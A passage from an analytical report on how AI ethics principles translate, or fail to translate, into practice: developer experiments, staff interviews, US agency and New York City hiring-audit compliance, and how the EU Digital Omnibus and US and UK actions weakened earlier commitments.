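A developer can agree with a principle and still build the same product as before. Researchers have studied how often this happens by running experiments, interviewing company staff and counting how many organisations complied with explicit rules. In these studies, a stated value changed very little by itself. Specific duties that somebody checked led organisations to produce many more documents, but often not ones that would help a patient or a job applicant.

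### Experiments with developers

An experiment from before the OECD Principles tested whether seeing the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, changes people's decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven dilemmas, such as whether to copy company data to a personal drive to work at home. About half saw the code first, and their answers did not differ significantly from the control group's on any of the eleven.

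The researchers had told the control group that strong ethical standards were the backbone of their imaginary company's culture, so the experiment compared a written code with a general statement of good intentions. A news story may have had more influence than the code. Nineteen students mentioned "Dieselgate", the scandal over Volkswagen software that cheated in emissions tests. None of them was willing to write similar software, and the other students were significantly more willing. But students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

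Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested whether mentioning dignity in a policy makes a difference. The participants were 194 students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning. Each had to explain an AI device that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness. The device grades an image of the eye from 0 to 4, and nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics or patients' homes. The students received a trained model and had to write general information about the device and an explanation of a single patient's result, a task of about eight hours.

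In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy, assigned at random. The short versions were a single sentence asking for plain-language documentation, taken from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a White House document without legal force. The long versions added a list of requirements, such as describing the system's limitations and explaining how to report harm. The stated purpose was to preserve the dignity of individuals in some versions and to help people and AI work together in others, while the rest gave no purpose. The students assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grades.

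The stated purpose made no detectable difference to how often the students complied or to what they wrote. Forty-six students had a version of the policy that mentioned dignity and 37 had one without a purpose, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. But even when the students wrote about the difficulties of the task, they rarely discussed what dignity might mean and complained mainly about having to use simple language. They seem to have ignored the purpose, which had much the same position in the policy as a recital has in an EU law.

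The longer list of requirements had little effect either. Students in all six groups tended to report the model's accuracy, whether or not their policy asked for it. Few named the organisation responsible for the device, though every version of the policy required it. Many also claimed to have complied when they plainly had not, which casts doubt on tools such as the expert group's ALTAI that rely on an organisation's own answers.

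In the next semester, 70 more students received the long list of requirements, and this time their grades depended on meeting them. They met most of the requirements more often than the earlier students had, including the one to describe the device's limitations. But only 20 percent reported which personal data the device used, and 47 percent explained how to report misuse or harm.

Most of the explanations would still have been of little use in a clinic. Across both experiments, Nahar and colleagues judged that 88 percent would make no sense to people without expertise in machine learning. One student, for example, printed a row of numbers showing how much each pixel along the top of the image contributed to the result. Almost half of the explanations for individual patients highlighted parts of the eye with no description of what the highlighting meant, and 22 percent relied on medical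 terms such as "neovascularization". Grading made no significant difference to these faults.

It did help with one other fault. More of the graded students, particularly in the general information for nurses, wrote about how people would use the device as well as the model inside it. The researchers think this is because the requirements on harm and reporting made the students look beyond the model. Such requirements may therefore be worth enforcing even when people treat them as boxes to tick.

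Hardly any students met the requirement to write at the reading level of an American eighth-grader, aged about 13. Only four of the explanations for individual patients passed. But the pass rate is a harsh measure of how clearly the students wrote, because the researchers used the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which depends only on the length of words and sentences. One of the handouts they thought suitable for patients includes the sentence "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition." By the formula, that sentence requires about 18 years of schooling, largely because the disease has a long name.

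### What a student experiment can show

The students resembled developers at the start of their careers. In the course as a whole, 63 percent had some data science experience from internships, research or jobs. The students had also just attended lectures on how to explain AI, which many working developers never do. But they had no doctor or user design specialist to consult, and a company that makes medical devices would normally have both. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a small software firm given only a policy than about a large manufacturer with a compliance department.

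Nahar and colleagues judged the explanations after interviewing medical professionals, patients and regulators, and they acknowledge that their knowledge of the subject may have made them stricter than ordinary users. No nurse or patient tested the explanations.

The finding about enforcement is also less secure than the one about purpose, because the researchers did not assign students at random to the two experiments. The graded students were a later class, and the researchers told them to write for nurses and patients, whereas the first class chose its own audience. The second policy no longer required students to name the responsible organisation, and the graded students named it no more often than the first class did. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that grading caused the other improvements. This check is reasonable but involves only one requirement.

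### What staff report from inside companies

Students working alone face no pressure from a manager to release a product quickly, so researchers have mostly used interviews to study that pressure. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and three colleagues interviewed 25 people who work on AI ethics, many of them current or former members of technology companies' responsible AI teams. The researchers call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to persuade engineers and product managers who do not report to them.

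*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI based on the same interviews, describes three main obstacles. Companies organise their work around product launches, so raising a fairness problem late means asking for a delay. They reward staff for results they can measure, and ethics is hard to measure. They also reorganise teams frequently, so an ethics specialist may spend months winning over a product manager who then moves to another department.

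Ali and her colleagues also found that people who raised ethical issues took a personal risk. The risk was particularly damaging for workers from marginalised backgrounds, whom AI ethics is supposed to protect.

In an earlier Spanish study, Javier Camacho Ibáñez and Mónica Villas Olmeda used 22 interviews and two focus groups to ask companies what they did about privacy, explainability and fairness. Their recommendations included rules for particular sectors, a specific code of ethics and training. The ACM experiment gives little reason to expect much from a code alone. The experiments don't show whether thorough training would help, since Nahar's students had only a few hours of training on explanations and none on how to talk to patients.

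Engineers interviewed for a University of Manchester study knew about AI's ethical risks but mostly lacked the power to address them. For the study, reported in *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the doctoral researcher Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. They readily identified problems such as unfair automated decisions, and described safeguards that they wanted but could not introduce. Vlasceanu reports that raising concerns harms engineers' careers and that their employers reward speed over rigour. She concludes that training individual engineers harder "is not going to make the difference".

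This seems to contradict Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2023, *AI Ethics*), who surveyed 99 practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries and found that a lack of ethical knowledge was among the most common obstacles. The two findings can both be right because practitioners need more than one kind of knowledge. An engineer may see that a hiring tool treats older applicants unfairly, yet not know how to explain it in a way those applicants would understand. Nahar's students mostly failed to write explanations of this kind. Training could help with that, but it would not give the engineer the authority to delay a launch.

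Khan and colleagues also found that 77 percent of their respondents thought their organisation considered ethics in its AI work or was developing policies on it. This figure is weak evidence about products. CheckPoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don’t Always Change Behaviour* (2026) reports on interviews by the Institute of Business Ethics and the training company Acteon, which suggest that an organisation can fail to notice the gap between its principles and its behaviour. If so, many people could truthfully report that their employer has a policy without knowing whether anyone follows it.

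The largest of these surveys covers more kinds of job. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, questioned 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, through a paid survey platform and online forums. They found a division of labour:

- managers and requirements analysts put ethics guidelines into development processes and often lead risk assessments
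- developers check the model's outputs and how well it works for different groups
- security and privacy staff mostly stay with encryption and access control

This division may work well if the groups talk to each other, but if they don't, a manager can write a fairness guideline that no developer turns into a test. Baldwin and colleagues cite work by Pant and colleagues in which unclear roles left people unsure who was responsible and often shifted accountability to users or senior management. Job titles are only a rough guide to familiarity with the principles, which Baldwin and colleagues found varied more within roles than between them.

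People who knew about AI regulation, especially the EU's AI Act, also tended to know more about ethical principles. The Act had been in force for only a few weeks when the survey was done, so enforcement can hardly explain this. People may have learned the principles from the law, or those who already cared about ethics may have kept up with the law.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
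|---|---|---|
| 25 interviews with AI ethics specialists | How they try to change products and what stops them | How often they succeed |
| 22 interviews and two focus groups, mainly on Spanish companies | Practices that companies describe | Whether the practices are typical or effective |
| Interviews with engineers, 2026 | Why engineers may not act on their concerns | How common this is |
| Survey of 99 practitioners and lawmakers | Which obstacles they consider important | Whether their employers' policies affect products |
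| Survey of 414 people | How reported practices differ between jobs | Whether people do what they report, or why |

Incentives are the most consistent obstacle in the interviews. The ethics specialists Ali interviewed and the engineers Vlasceanu interviewed both describe employers that reward fast delivery more than careful work. Unclear responsibility and weak authority also recur. The evidence on reorganisations comes only from Ali's study of technology companies, and reorganisations might not be a problem in a hospital or bank with more stable departments. The interviewees may also notice resistance more than their colleagues do, particularly the specialists whose job is to overcome it. None of these researchers followed a group of products from first design to final release, which would show how often an objection changed something.

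### US agencies with explicit duties

Compliance is easier to measure where a government has attached specific duties to its principles. In a 2020 executive order, which bound federal agencies, the US president set out nine principles for government AI, including that it should be understandable, transparent and accountable. The order also required agencies to publish an inventory of how they used AI and update it every year.

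Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked this order, an earlier one on American leadership in AI and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They divided the three texts into 45 requirements and searched for public evidence of each one in late 2022. They could confirm that the government had carried out about 27 percent and had missed the deadline for 16 percent. For the remaining 58 percent they found no conclusive evidence either way. (They put the number carried out at 11, but 27 percent of 45 is 12, which also makes the three groups add up.)

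Deadlines had mixed results. Under the two orders, agencies more often carried out requirements that specified a date and a product, such as a report. But the government met none of the four dated requirements in the AI in Government Act, one of which was to issue guidance on buying AI and reducing discriminatory effects.

The next table shows the counts for single duties, together with two from New York City's law on hiring software.

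| Duty | Organisations examined | Visible compliance | What a missing document may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies publish a plan for regulating AI, due May 2021 | 41 | 5 (12%) | The duty may not have covered the agency |
| Federal agencies publish an inventory of AI uses, due March 2022 | 220 | 52 (24%) | The agency may not have used AI |
| Large federal agencies publish a compliance plan or declare that they use no AI, due 2024 | 35 | 30 (86%) | The agency was probably late or in breach |
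| New York employers publish a bias audit, from July 2023 | 391 | 18 (5%) | The employer may not use a tool the law covers |
| New York employers notify applicants, from July 2023 | 391 | 13 (3%) | The employer may send notices privately |

The figure of 41 agencies is the researchers' own estimate. The first order applied to agencies that had regulatory powers and did enough AI work, but the White House had not published a list. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the responsible committee which agencies the order covered, but got no answer. Some of the 36 agencies without a plan may therefore not have needed one, though the Department of Transportation, which oversees aviation and car safety, very likely did.

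It was unclear whether an agency that used no AI had to publish an empty inventory, and many of the 220 agencies were small. Of the 125 agencies with more than 400 employees, 78 (62 percent) had no published inventory. Even among large agencies with known uses of AI, Lawrence and colleagues found that nearly half had not published one.

Some agencies published documents that contained little information. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan. The Department of Housing and Urban Development published an inventory that listed no uses of AI, although earlier research for a federal advisory body had found some. The Department of Health and Human Services, by contrast, listed 11 relevant laws, more than 32 collections of AI-related information and four planned regulatory actions. It already had an AI strategy and a playbook on trustworthy AI, so its staff had existing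 work to build on.

Lawrence and colleagues recommended that future rules specify which agencies they covered, what counted as AI and how to interpret a missing reply. The next set of rules required agencies to publish either a compliance plan or a written statement that they did not use AI, which made it much harder for them to justify publishing nothing. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86 percent of the large agencies had published one or the other by October 2024, compared with 12 percent for the earlier plans.

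The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the later percentage covers only 35 large agencies. Among all 266 federal agencies in the assessment, 55 had published a plan or a statement. Besides the change in wording, agencies had to appoint chief AI officers, and the White House paid more attention to the results. These counts don't show which of the three changes mattered most.

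The content of the plans improved less than the response rate. Of the 42 agencies that filed a full plan, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI. Twenty-five reported writing guidance on generative AI, but only 14 mentioned safeguards and oversight for it, and nine explained how these worked. Eighty-nine percent of the publicly named chief AI officers had another main job, such as chief information officer. Nearly two thirds of agencies had not specifically asked Congress for AI funding for 2025, although Stanford HAI notes that the budget was uncertain at the time.

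### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 tried to make fairness in hiring checkable by requiring employers to publish a number. It applies to software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, post a summary "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites, and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or how highly it scores them, and reports the comparison as an impact ratio.

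Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a ratio but sets no minimum. An employer can therefore comply with a ratio of 0.5, though it may face a claim under other discrimination laws. Keeping the audit secret breaks the law, even if the ratio is 0.95. The city hoped that applicants would avoid employers with poor results and that employers would choose fairer tools.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as jobseekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. *Null Compliance* uses its title term for cases in which an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation, and it lists seven possible reasons a document might be missing. The second column of the table gives a rough legal reading of each reason.

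| Possible reason for a missing document | Would this break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| The employer has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| The employer sends the notice by email or post | No |
| The documents are somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |
| The employer has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
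| The employer is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| The employer has an audit but prefers not to publish it | Yes |

The second reason is the most troublesome, because the employer decides whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Suppose two supermarket chains buy the same program. One bases 60 percent of each decision on the score, and the other bases 30 percent on the score and 70 percent on the interview. Only the first needs an audit, although the program may treat applicants equally badly at both. Applicants can't see the weights, so they don't know whether to expect an audit.

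Nearly all the published audits gave ratios above 0.8, the level that the four-fifths rule treats as acceptable. This is weak evidence that hiring tools in New York are fair, because an employer with a low ratio has good reason to keep it secret. Publishing it could help someone bring a discrimination case. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, and the researchers point out that a discrimination case can cost far more.

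New York State's Comptroller later audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). According to the Comptroller's newsletter, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying violations, particularly where employers did not disclose that they used AI. The students had run into the same problem.

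But the department could have found more problems than it did. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company's blog post, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, whereas the state auditors found at least 17 possible ones. The department had received only two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants rarely know that software has ranked them, and those who did want to complain might not have got through. The city's staff correctly directed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls about hiring software.

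The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. The study could show how many people lost a job opportunity because of a tool, and whether employers changed their tools after seeing a bad result. The impact ratios in the published audits show neither.

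The city has a similar problem with its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that another state audit noted the city relies on its agencies to report what AI they use. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The increase may mean that agencies have become more open, are using more AI, or both.

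### Cases in which conduct changed

Principles have sometimes changed products. In June 2022, when Microsoft published the second version of its internal Responsible AI Standard, it announced that it would withdraw features of its face analysis service that claimed to infer people's emotions, age and gender. Existing customers had a year to stop using them. The standard may not have been the only cause, because researchers had criticised emotion recognition for years. Microsoft controlled the service, so it could remove the features without persuading another organisation, and customers could easily confirm that they were gone. Few of the ethics specialists in Ali's study had similar authority over a product.

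A 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave US federal agencies a similar choice. By 3 April 2026, they had to either apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact AI", meaning AI that could significantly affect the public, or stop using it. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm and staff training.

This duty avoids several weaknesses of the earlier rules. It applies to particular systems, so an agency cannot meet it with a general plan. An official who misses the deadline is supposed to lose the use of the software, so the department that wants it has a reason to pay for the tests. In the technology companies Ali studied, teams usually had the opposite incentive, because they gained by releasing a product before anyone had resolved the ethical concerns.

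The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements. Others still had work to complete, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. These are mostly the agencies' own accounts, and an agency can complete an impact assessment with as little detail as the Department of Energy once put in its plan.

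Some agencies had reclassified systems instead, so that the safeguards no longer applied. This may have corrected a mistake, such as listing a program that only schedules meetings, or it may have been a way to keep using a risky system without testing it. Like New York's employers, the agencies make the first decision about whether the duty applies, and an outsider would need to see their reasons to judge whether that decision was right.

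## How commitments are weakened or removed after adoption

A US agency can avoid the safeguards for a system by reclassifying it, without any change to the rule. Governments and legislators can also change the rule itself, including in ways less drastic than deleting it. The table lists six ways, with a documented case of each.

| Route | Case | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A later date | The EU's duties for high-risk systems | The same duties, 12 or 16 months later |
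| A softer verb | AI literacy in the AI Act | A duty to take measures, with no level to reach |
| A narrower definition | "Safety component" in the AI Act | The same duties, possibly for fewer systems |
| Transfer to another law | AI in machinery | A deadline for the Commission to write matching rules |
| A move to an optional list | Discrimination risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Risks that a provider may decide to set aside |
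| Repeal | The US executive order on AI of 2023 | Nothing of the order itself |

The changes to dates, literacy, safety components and machinery all come from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The changes that matter in the Omnibus are in the articles and annexes. Its first recital still describes the AI Act as promoting "human-centric and trustworthy AI" with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The matching recital in the original Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), also mentions democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. Leaving these out of the new recital has no legal effect, because Article 1 of the Act still lists them.

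| Subject | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | AI Act since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy of staff | Measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" | Measures "to support the development of AI literacy", with no guaranteed level for any individual |
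| Safety component | Has a safety function (undefined), or endangers health, safety or property if it fails | The same, but a safety function now means that "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" |
| AI in machinery | The high-risk duties apply directly | The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation |

### The delay and the reasons for it

In the recitals, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay besides the late standards. Many member states had not set up their authorities in time, and without standards and authorities, companies would have faced higher costs than expected. Neither the companies that had to comply nor the people the duties protect were at fault, but those people now have to wait longer for protection.

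The Commission originally proposed that the duties for listed uses start six months after it confirmed that standards or other aids were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. According to the European Union's parliamentary research service, two telecommunications associations wanted a full year after the standards, while consumer and civil society groups opposed the delay. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred fixed dates. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but it may again arrive before the standards are complete.

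A delay keeps the whole duty but reduces the number of systems it covers, because Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore go on selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the original timetable, it would have had to start selling the tool before August 2026 to qualify for the exemption. The Omnibus also clarifies that one unit sold in time exempts later units of the same type and model.

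The delay could therefore become a lasting exemption for some systems. This will probably matter more for a lift that stays in production for years than for hiring software, which vendors often redesign. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### AI literacy

The literacy duty in Article 4 had applied for well over a year when the legislators weakened it. The duty also binds the many firms with no high-risk systems. For example, a travel agency that uses a chatbot to answer customers has to do something to help its staff understand the chatbot's limits.

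The Commission wanted to weaken companies' training duty more than the legislators eventually did. Under its proposal, the Commission and member states "shall encourage" companies to train their staff (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals*, 2025). The article would have kept the word "shall", but companies would no longer have had a duty. Checking whether a duty has survived therefore means looking at the subject of the sentence as well as the verb.

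Cost savings were a large part of the Commission's argument for changing the AI Act. It estimated that its changes would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Just over half of that, €222.75 million, was to come from the change to AI literacy, according to the European Union's research service. Companies will presumably save less under the final text, since they still have to take AI literacy measures. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, saying its amendments were technical. Its estimate does not include the cost of mistakes by untrained staff.

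The European Data Protection Board, the European Data Protection Supervisor and a European doctors' association all opposed the Commission's version. The compromise keeps the duty on companies but makes it harder to breach. Under the old wording, an inspector could have tested the travel agency's staff, found that none of them knew the chatbot invented refund rules, and argued that their level of AI literacy was not sufficient. Under the compromise, the agency can answer that it held a course. The old wording was also weak, because the legislators never defined a sufficient level and asked for it only "to their best extent". Once Article 26 applies, it will still require staff who oversee high-risk systems to be competent and trained.

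### Safety components and machinery

Under the EU AI Act, AI in a regulated product is generally high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party assessment. The old definition of "safety component", on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, did not explain what a safety function was. Legislators feared that manufacturers would have to treat harmless features as high-risk, so they tied the definition to the provider's intended purpose for the component and excluded systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or certain other purposes unrelated to safety.

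This gives the provider more influence over the classification, but the new Article 6(1b) limits that influence by treating any system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component. Suppose a lift manufacturer uses AI to shorten waiting times. The system's purpose is efficiency, so it has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if a fault could make the doors close on a passenger. The narrowing is therefore probably modest, though much depends on how honestly manufacturers analyse possible faults.

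Legislators made a larger change when they moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, but only a few of its provisions apply to products under the laws in Section B. By August 2028, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which it writes itself. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but can't amend it.

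Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, present the European Trade Union Confederation's objection. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person, so the driver has to stop it. Without proper records, nobody could establish whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that the safeguards will remain unsettled until 2028, and that the standards manufacturers may use in the meantime cannot create protection that the law does not guarantee.

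The complaint about timing applies to other products as well, because the general delay also postpones the high-risk duties for AI in toys and lifts to August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, forklifts will get their rules no later than lifts. The unions' worry about the content of those rules is better founded. The European Union requires the Commission to carry over the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the provider's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents. It does not require the Commission to carry over Article 26, under which an employer would have had to tell staff about the system and suspend it if it seemed dangerous. Other workplace safety law may fill this gap, but the Omnibus does not ensure that it will.

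The official reason for the transfer was that two laws might overlap. Ståhl and Romani reply that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. Recital 37 of the Omnibus supports them by listing three existing provisions that let companies combine checks under the AI Act with those under product law. More changes of this kind are likely, because by August 2027 the Commission must identify other products for which it can limit the AI Act's duties. It may limit them only where product law protects people at least as well.

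### What the Omnibus strengthened

The legislators weakened parts of the Act but also strengthened it. They added bans on intimate and child abuse material and gave the AI Office more power. With some exceptions, the Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

Officials of the AI Office may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to give them access to its systems. They can make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover. They must publish their decisions. If a national authority asks the Office to look into a suspected breach, the Office has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why.

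The AI Office can also fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including the softened AI literacy duty in Article 4, for which the Act otherwise sets no maximum fine. The developer of a major chatbot that did nothing to train its staff could therefore face an EU fine, while the travel agency's penalty would depend on national law. The effect of these powers will depend on the Office's staff and money. Under the Omnibus, the Office is to receive "adequate resources", but the EU's budget procedure will determine the amount.

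Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must now ask the market surveillance authority for documents, which it obtains from the company if necessary. The effect of this change is harder to judge. It adds a step, but the surveillance authority must help without undue delay, and these bodies keep any other powers they have to ask the company directly.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the EU should have cut far more. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave the EU more time. She has a point about the central requirements, since a hiring tool placed on the market in 2028 will need risk management, documented data, logs and human oversight, much as the legislators decided in 2024. But the changes are more than cosmetic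 for a forklift driver, or for an applicant ranked by a tool that reached the market during the delay. Raposo is mainly concerned with what companies will eventually have to do, while the unions are mainly concerned with who is protected in the meantime and under which law.

### Fundamental rights in the code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for such models. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines to include negative effects on fundamental rights. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code between September 2024 and July 2025 with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

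| Version | Treatment of fundamental rights |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Large-scale discrimination is one of six systemic risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | A separate list of additional risks "for consideration" includes fundamental rights |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Discrimination is on the optional list; four risks remain compulsory |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four risks are compulsory, but providers must also look for other systemic risks |

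The four compulsory risks are help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. If a model gave lower marks to CVs with foreign names, and hundreds of recruitment firms built their software on it, the provider could have left this problem out of its assessment under the third draft.

In *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Harris and Caroli accused the code's drafters of faulty logic. Two of the three belonged to the working group on the code, and Laura Caroli had helped to write the AI Act as a parliamentary staff member. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that under the Act the code was clearly meant to cover fundamental rights. According to a joint letter published by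 CDT (2025), outside assessors would in practice examine only the risks that the provider had selected, and a recruitment firm might get no information about the others.

The drafters' narrower list had some basis in the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. Discrimination doesn't clearly fit that definition, because a weak model can discriminate too, and the Act covers biased hiring through its rules for high-risk systems. The argument for the narrower list has become less convincing since the Omnibus postponed those rules.

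The final code is a compromise. According to *EU's General-Purpose AI Code*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, providers must list risks that could be systemic, using factors such as whether a risk grows with the model's capabilities or can spread through the products built on it. The provider of the biased model could no longer ignore the problem, but could still conclude that it was not systemic. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told IAPP that important provisions on fundamental rights had made it into the final version. That is true compared with the third draft, but discrimination had a more secure place in the first.

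Nobody had adopted the drafts, so moving a risk from one of their lists to another did not remove an existing duty. The move was a weakening compared with the Act, whose definition already included fundamental rights.

### Reversals in the United States and the United Kingdom

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, and it included equity and civil rights among its principles. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later, in an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", he told officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or withdraw any that conflicted with the new policy.

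The repeal of Biden's executive order on AI did not remove every safeguard. The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum kept minimum safeguards for federal agencies, but merged the Biden administration's two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into one called "high-impact AI". The new label does not mention rights.

In July 2025, the White House published an AI action plan that recommended revising the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI risk management framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The framework is voluntary, so deleting a passage would not end a legal duty, but companies use it to decide what to check. The original version, published in January 2023, asks organisations to prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in their workforce when they manage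 AI risks. It also lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. The action plan does not mention harmful bias, so it is unclear whether a new version would keep the wording on fairness.

When the British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it planned to evaluate models for effects on society, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as well as for dangerous capabilities. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit, announcing that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said at the same time that the institute's work would not change. That may have been nearly true of its daily work, much of which already concerned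 security, but the government had promised broader work in the founding document. A specialised institute may well do better tests, and other British regulators still deal with discrimination, though they may not have the same access to unreleased models.

### How to tell an open reversal from a quiet removal

In an open reversal, a government says which commitment it is giving up and defends the decision. Trump's repeal is the clearest case. Voters and courts know what they are judging, and a later president can restore the order by name. The British announcement was fairly open about bias, although the minister's assurance made the change sound smaller. In a quiet removal, the stated values stay the same but a duty is dropped from a definition, an annex or a list. The people responsible may have good reasons and no intention of hiding the change, but outsiders can easily miss it.

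The Omnibus contains both kinds. The legislators announced the new dates and explained them at length. A line near the end is much less visible: "in Annex VIII, section B, points 7 and 9 are deleted". Section B covers systems for listed uses, such as hiring, that a provider considers not to be high-risk. The provider must still register such a system in the EU database. The 2024 text also required it to summarise briefly why it considered the system not to be high-risk (point 7) and to name the countries where the system was available (point 9).

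The Commission had wanted to abolish this registration altogether, so reports that Parliament and the Council had saved it were correct. In recital 22, the European Union says it is "streamlining the content" but doesn't say what it is leaving out. An authority can still request the provider's full assessment, but a journalist can now see only which exemption the provider relied on, and no longer why the provider thought it applied.

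A reader can find such changes by comparing versions in a few steps:

1. Find the text in force before the change and the amending law. An official summary is not enough. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 4* page, for example, says that providers "should" take measures, where the article says "shall".
2. Compare who has the duty, what the verb is and when the duty starts.
3. Look up every defined term the duty depends on. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* gives the old and new definitions of "safety component" together.
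4. Follow each deletion to the old text, including the annexes, and check whether the passage has moved to another law.
5. Read the recitals or the press release for a reason. If they explain a change only in general terms, look at what the lobby groups and the institutions had asked for.

Drafts also need to be compared in full, including their appendices. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) gave stakeholders until 30 March to comment in writing. Someone who compared only the main commitments could have missed that discrimination had moved to the optional list, which was in an appendix.

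Comparing texts does not reveal changes in enforcement. If a national authority has no trained inspectors in December 2027, employers will have little reason to fear an inspection, even though the duty of human oversight will have the same wording as in 2024. A reader would need the authority's budget and inspection records to detect this change.

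## Whether vague values constrain or legitimise

The Digital Omnibus weakened several duties in the AI Act, but its first recital still promises human-centric and trustworthy AI. A sceptic would say that such words legitimise, because they win trust for legislators and companies regardless of what those groups go on to do. A defender would say that they constrain, because critics can quote them back at the people who wrote them, and judges and later legislators can build on them. Choosing between these views requires knowing what evidence would count against each.

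### Why drafters choose vague words

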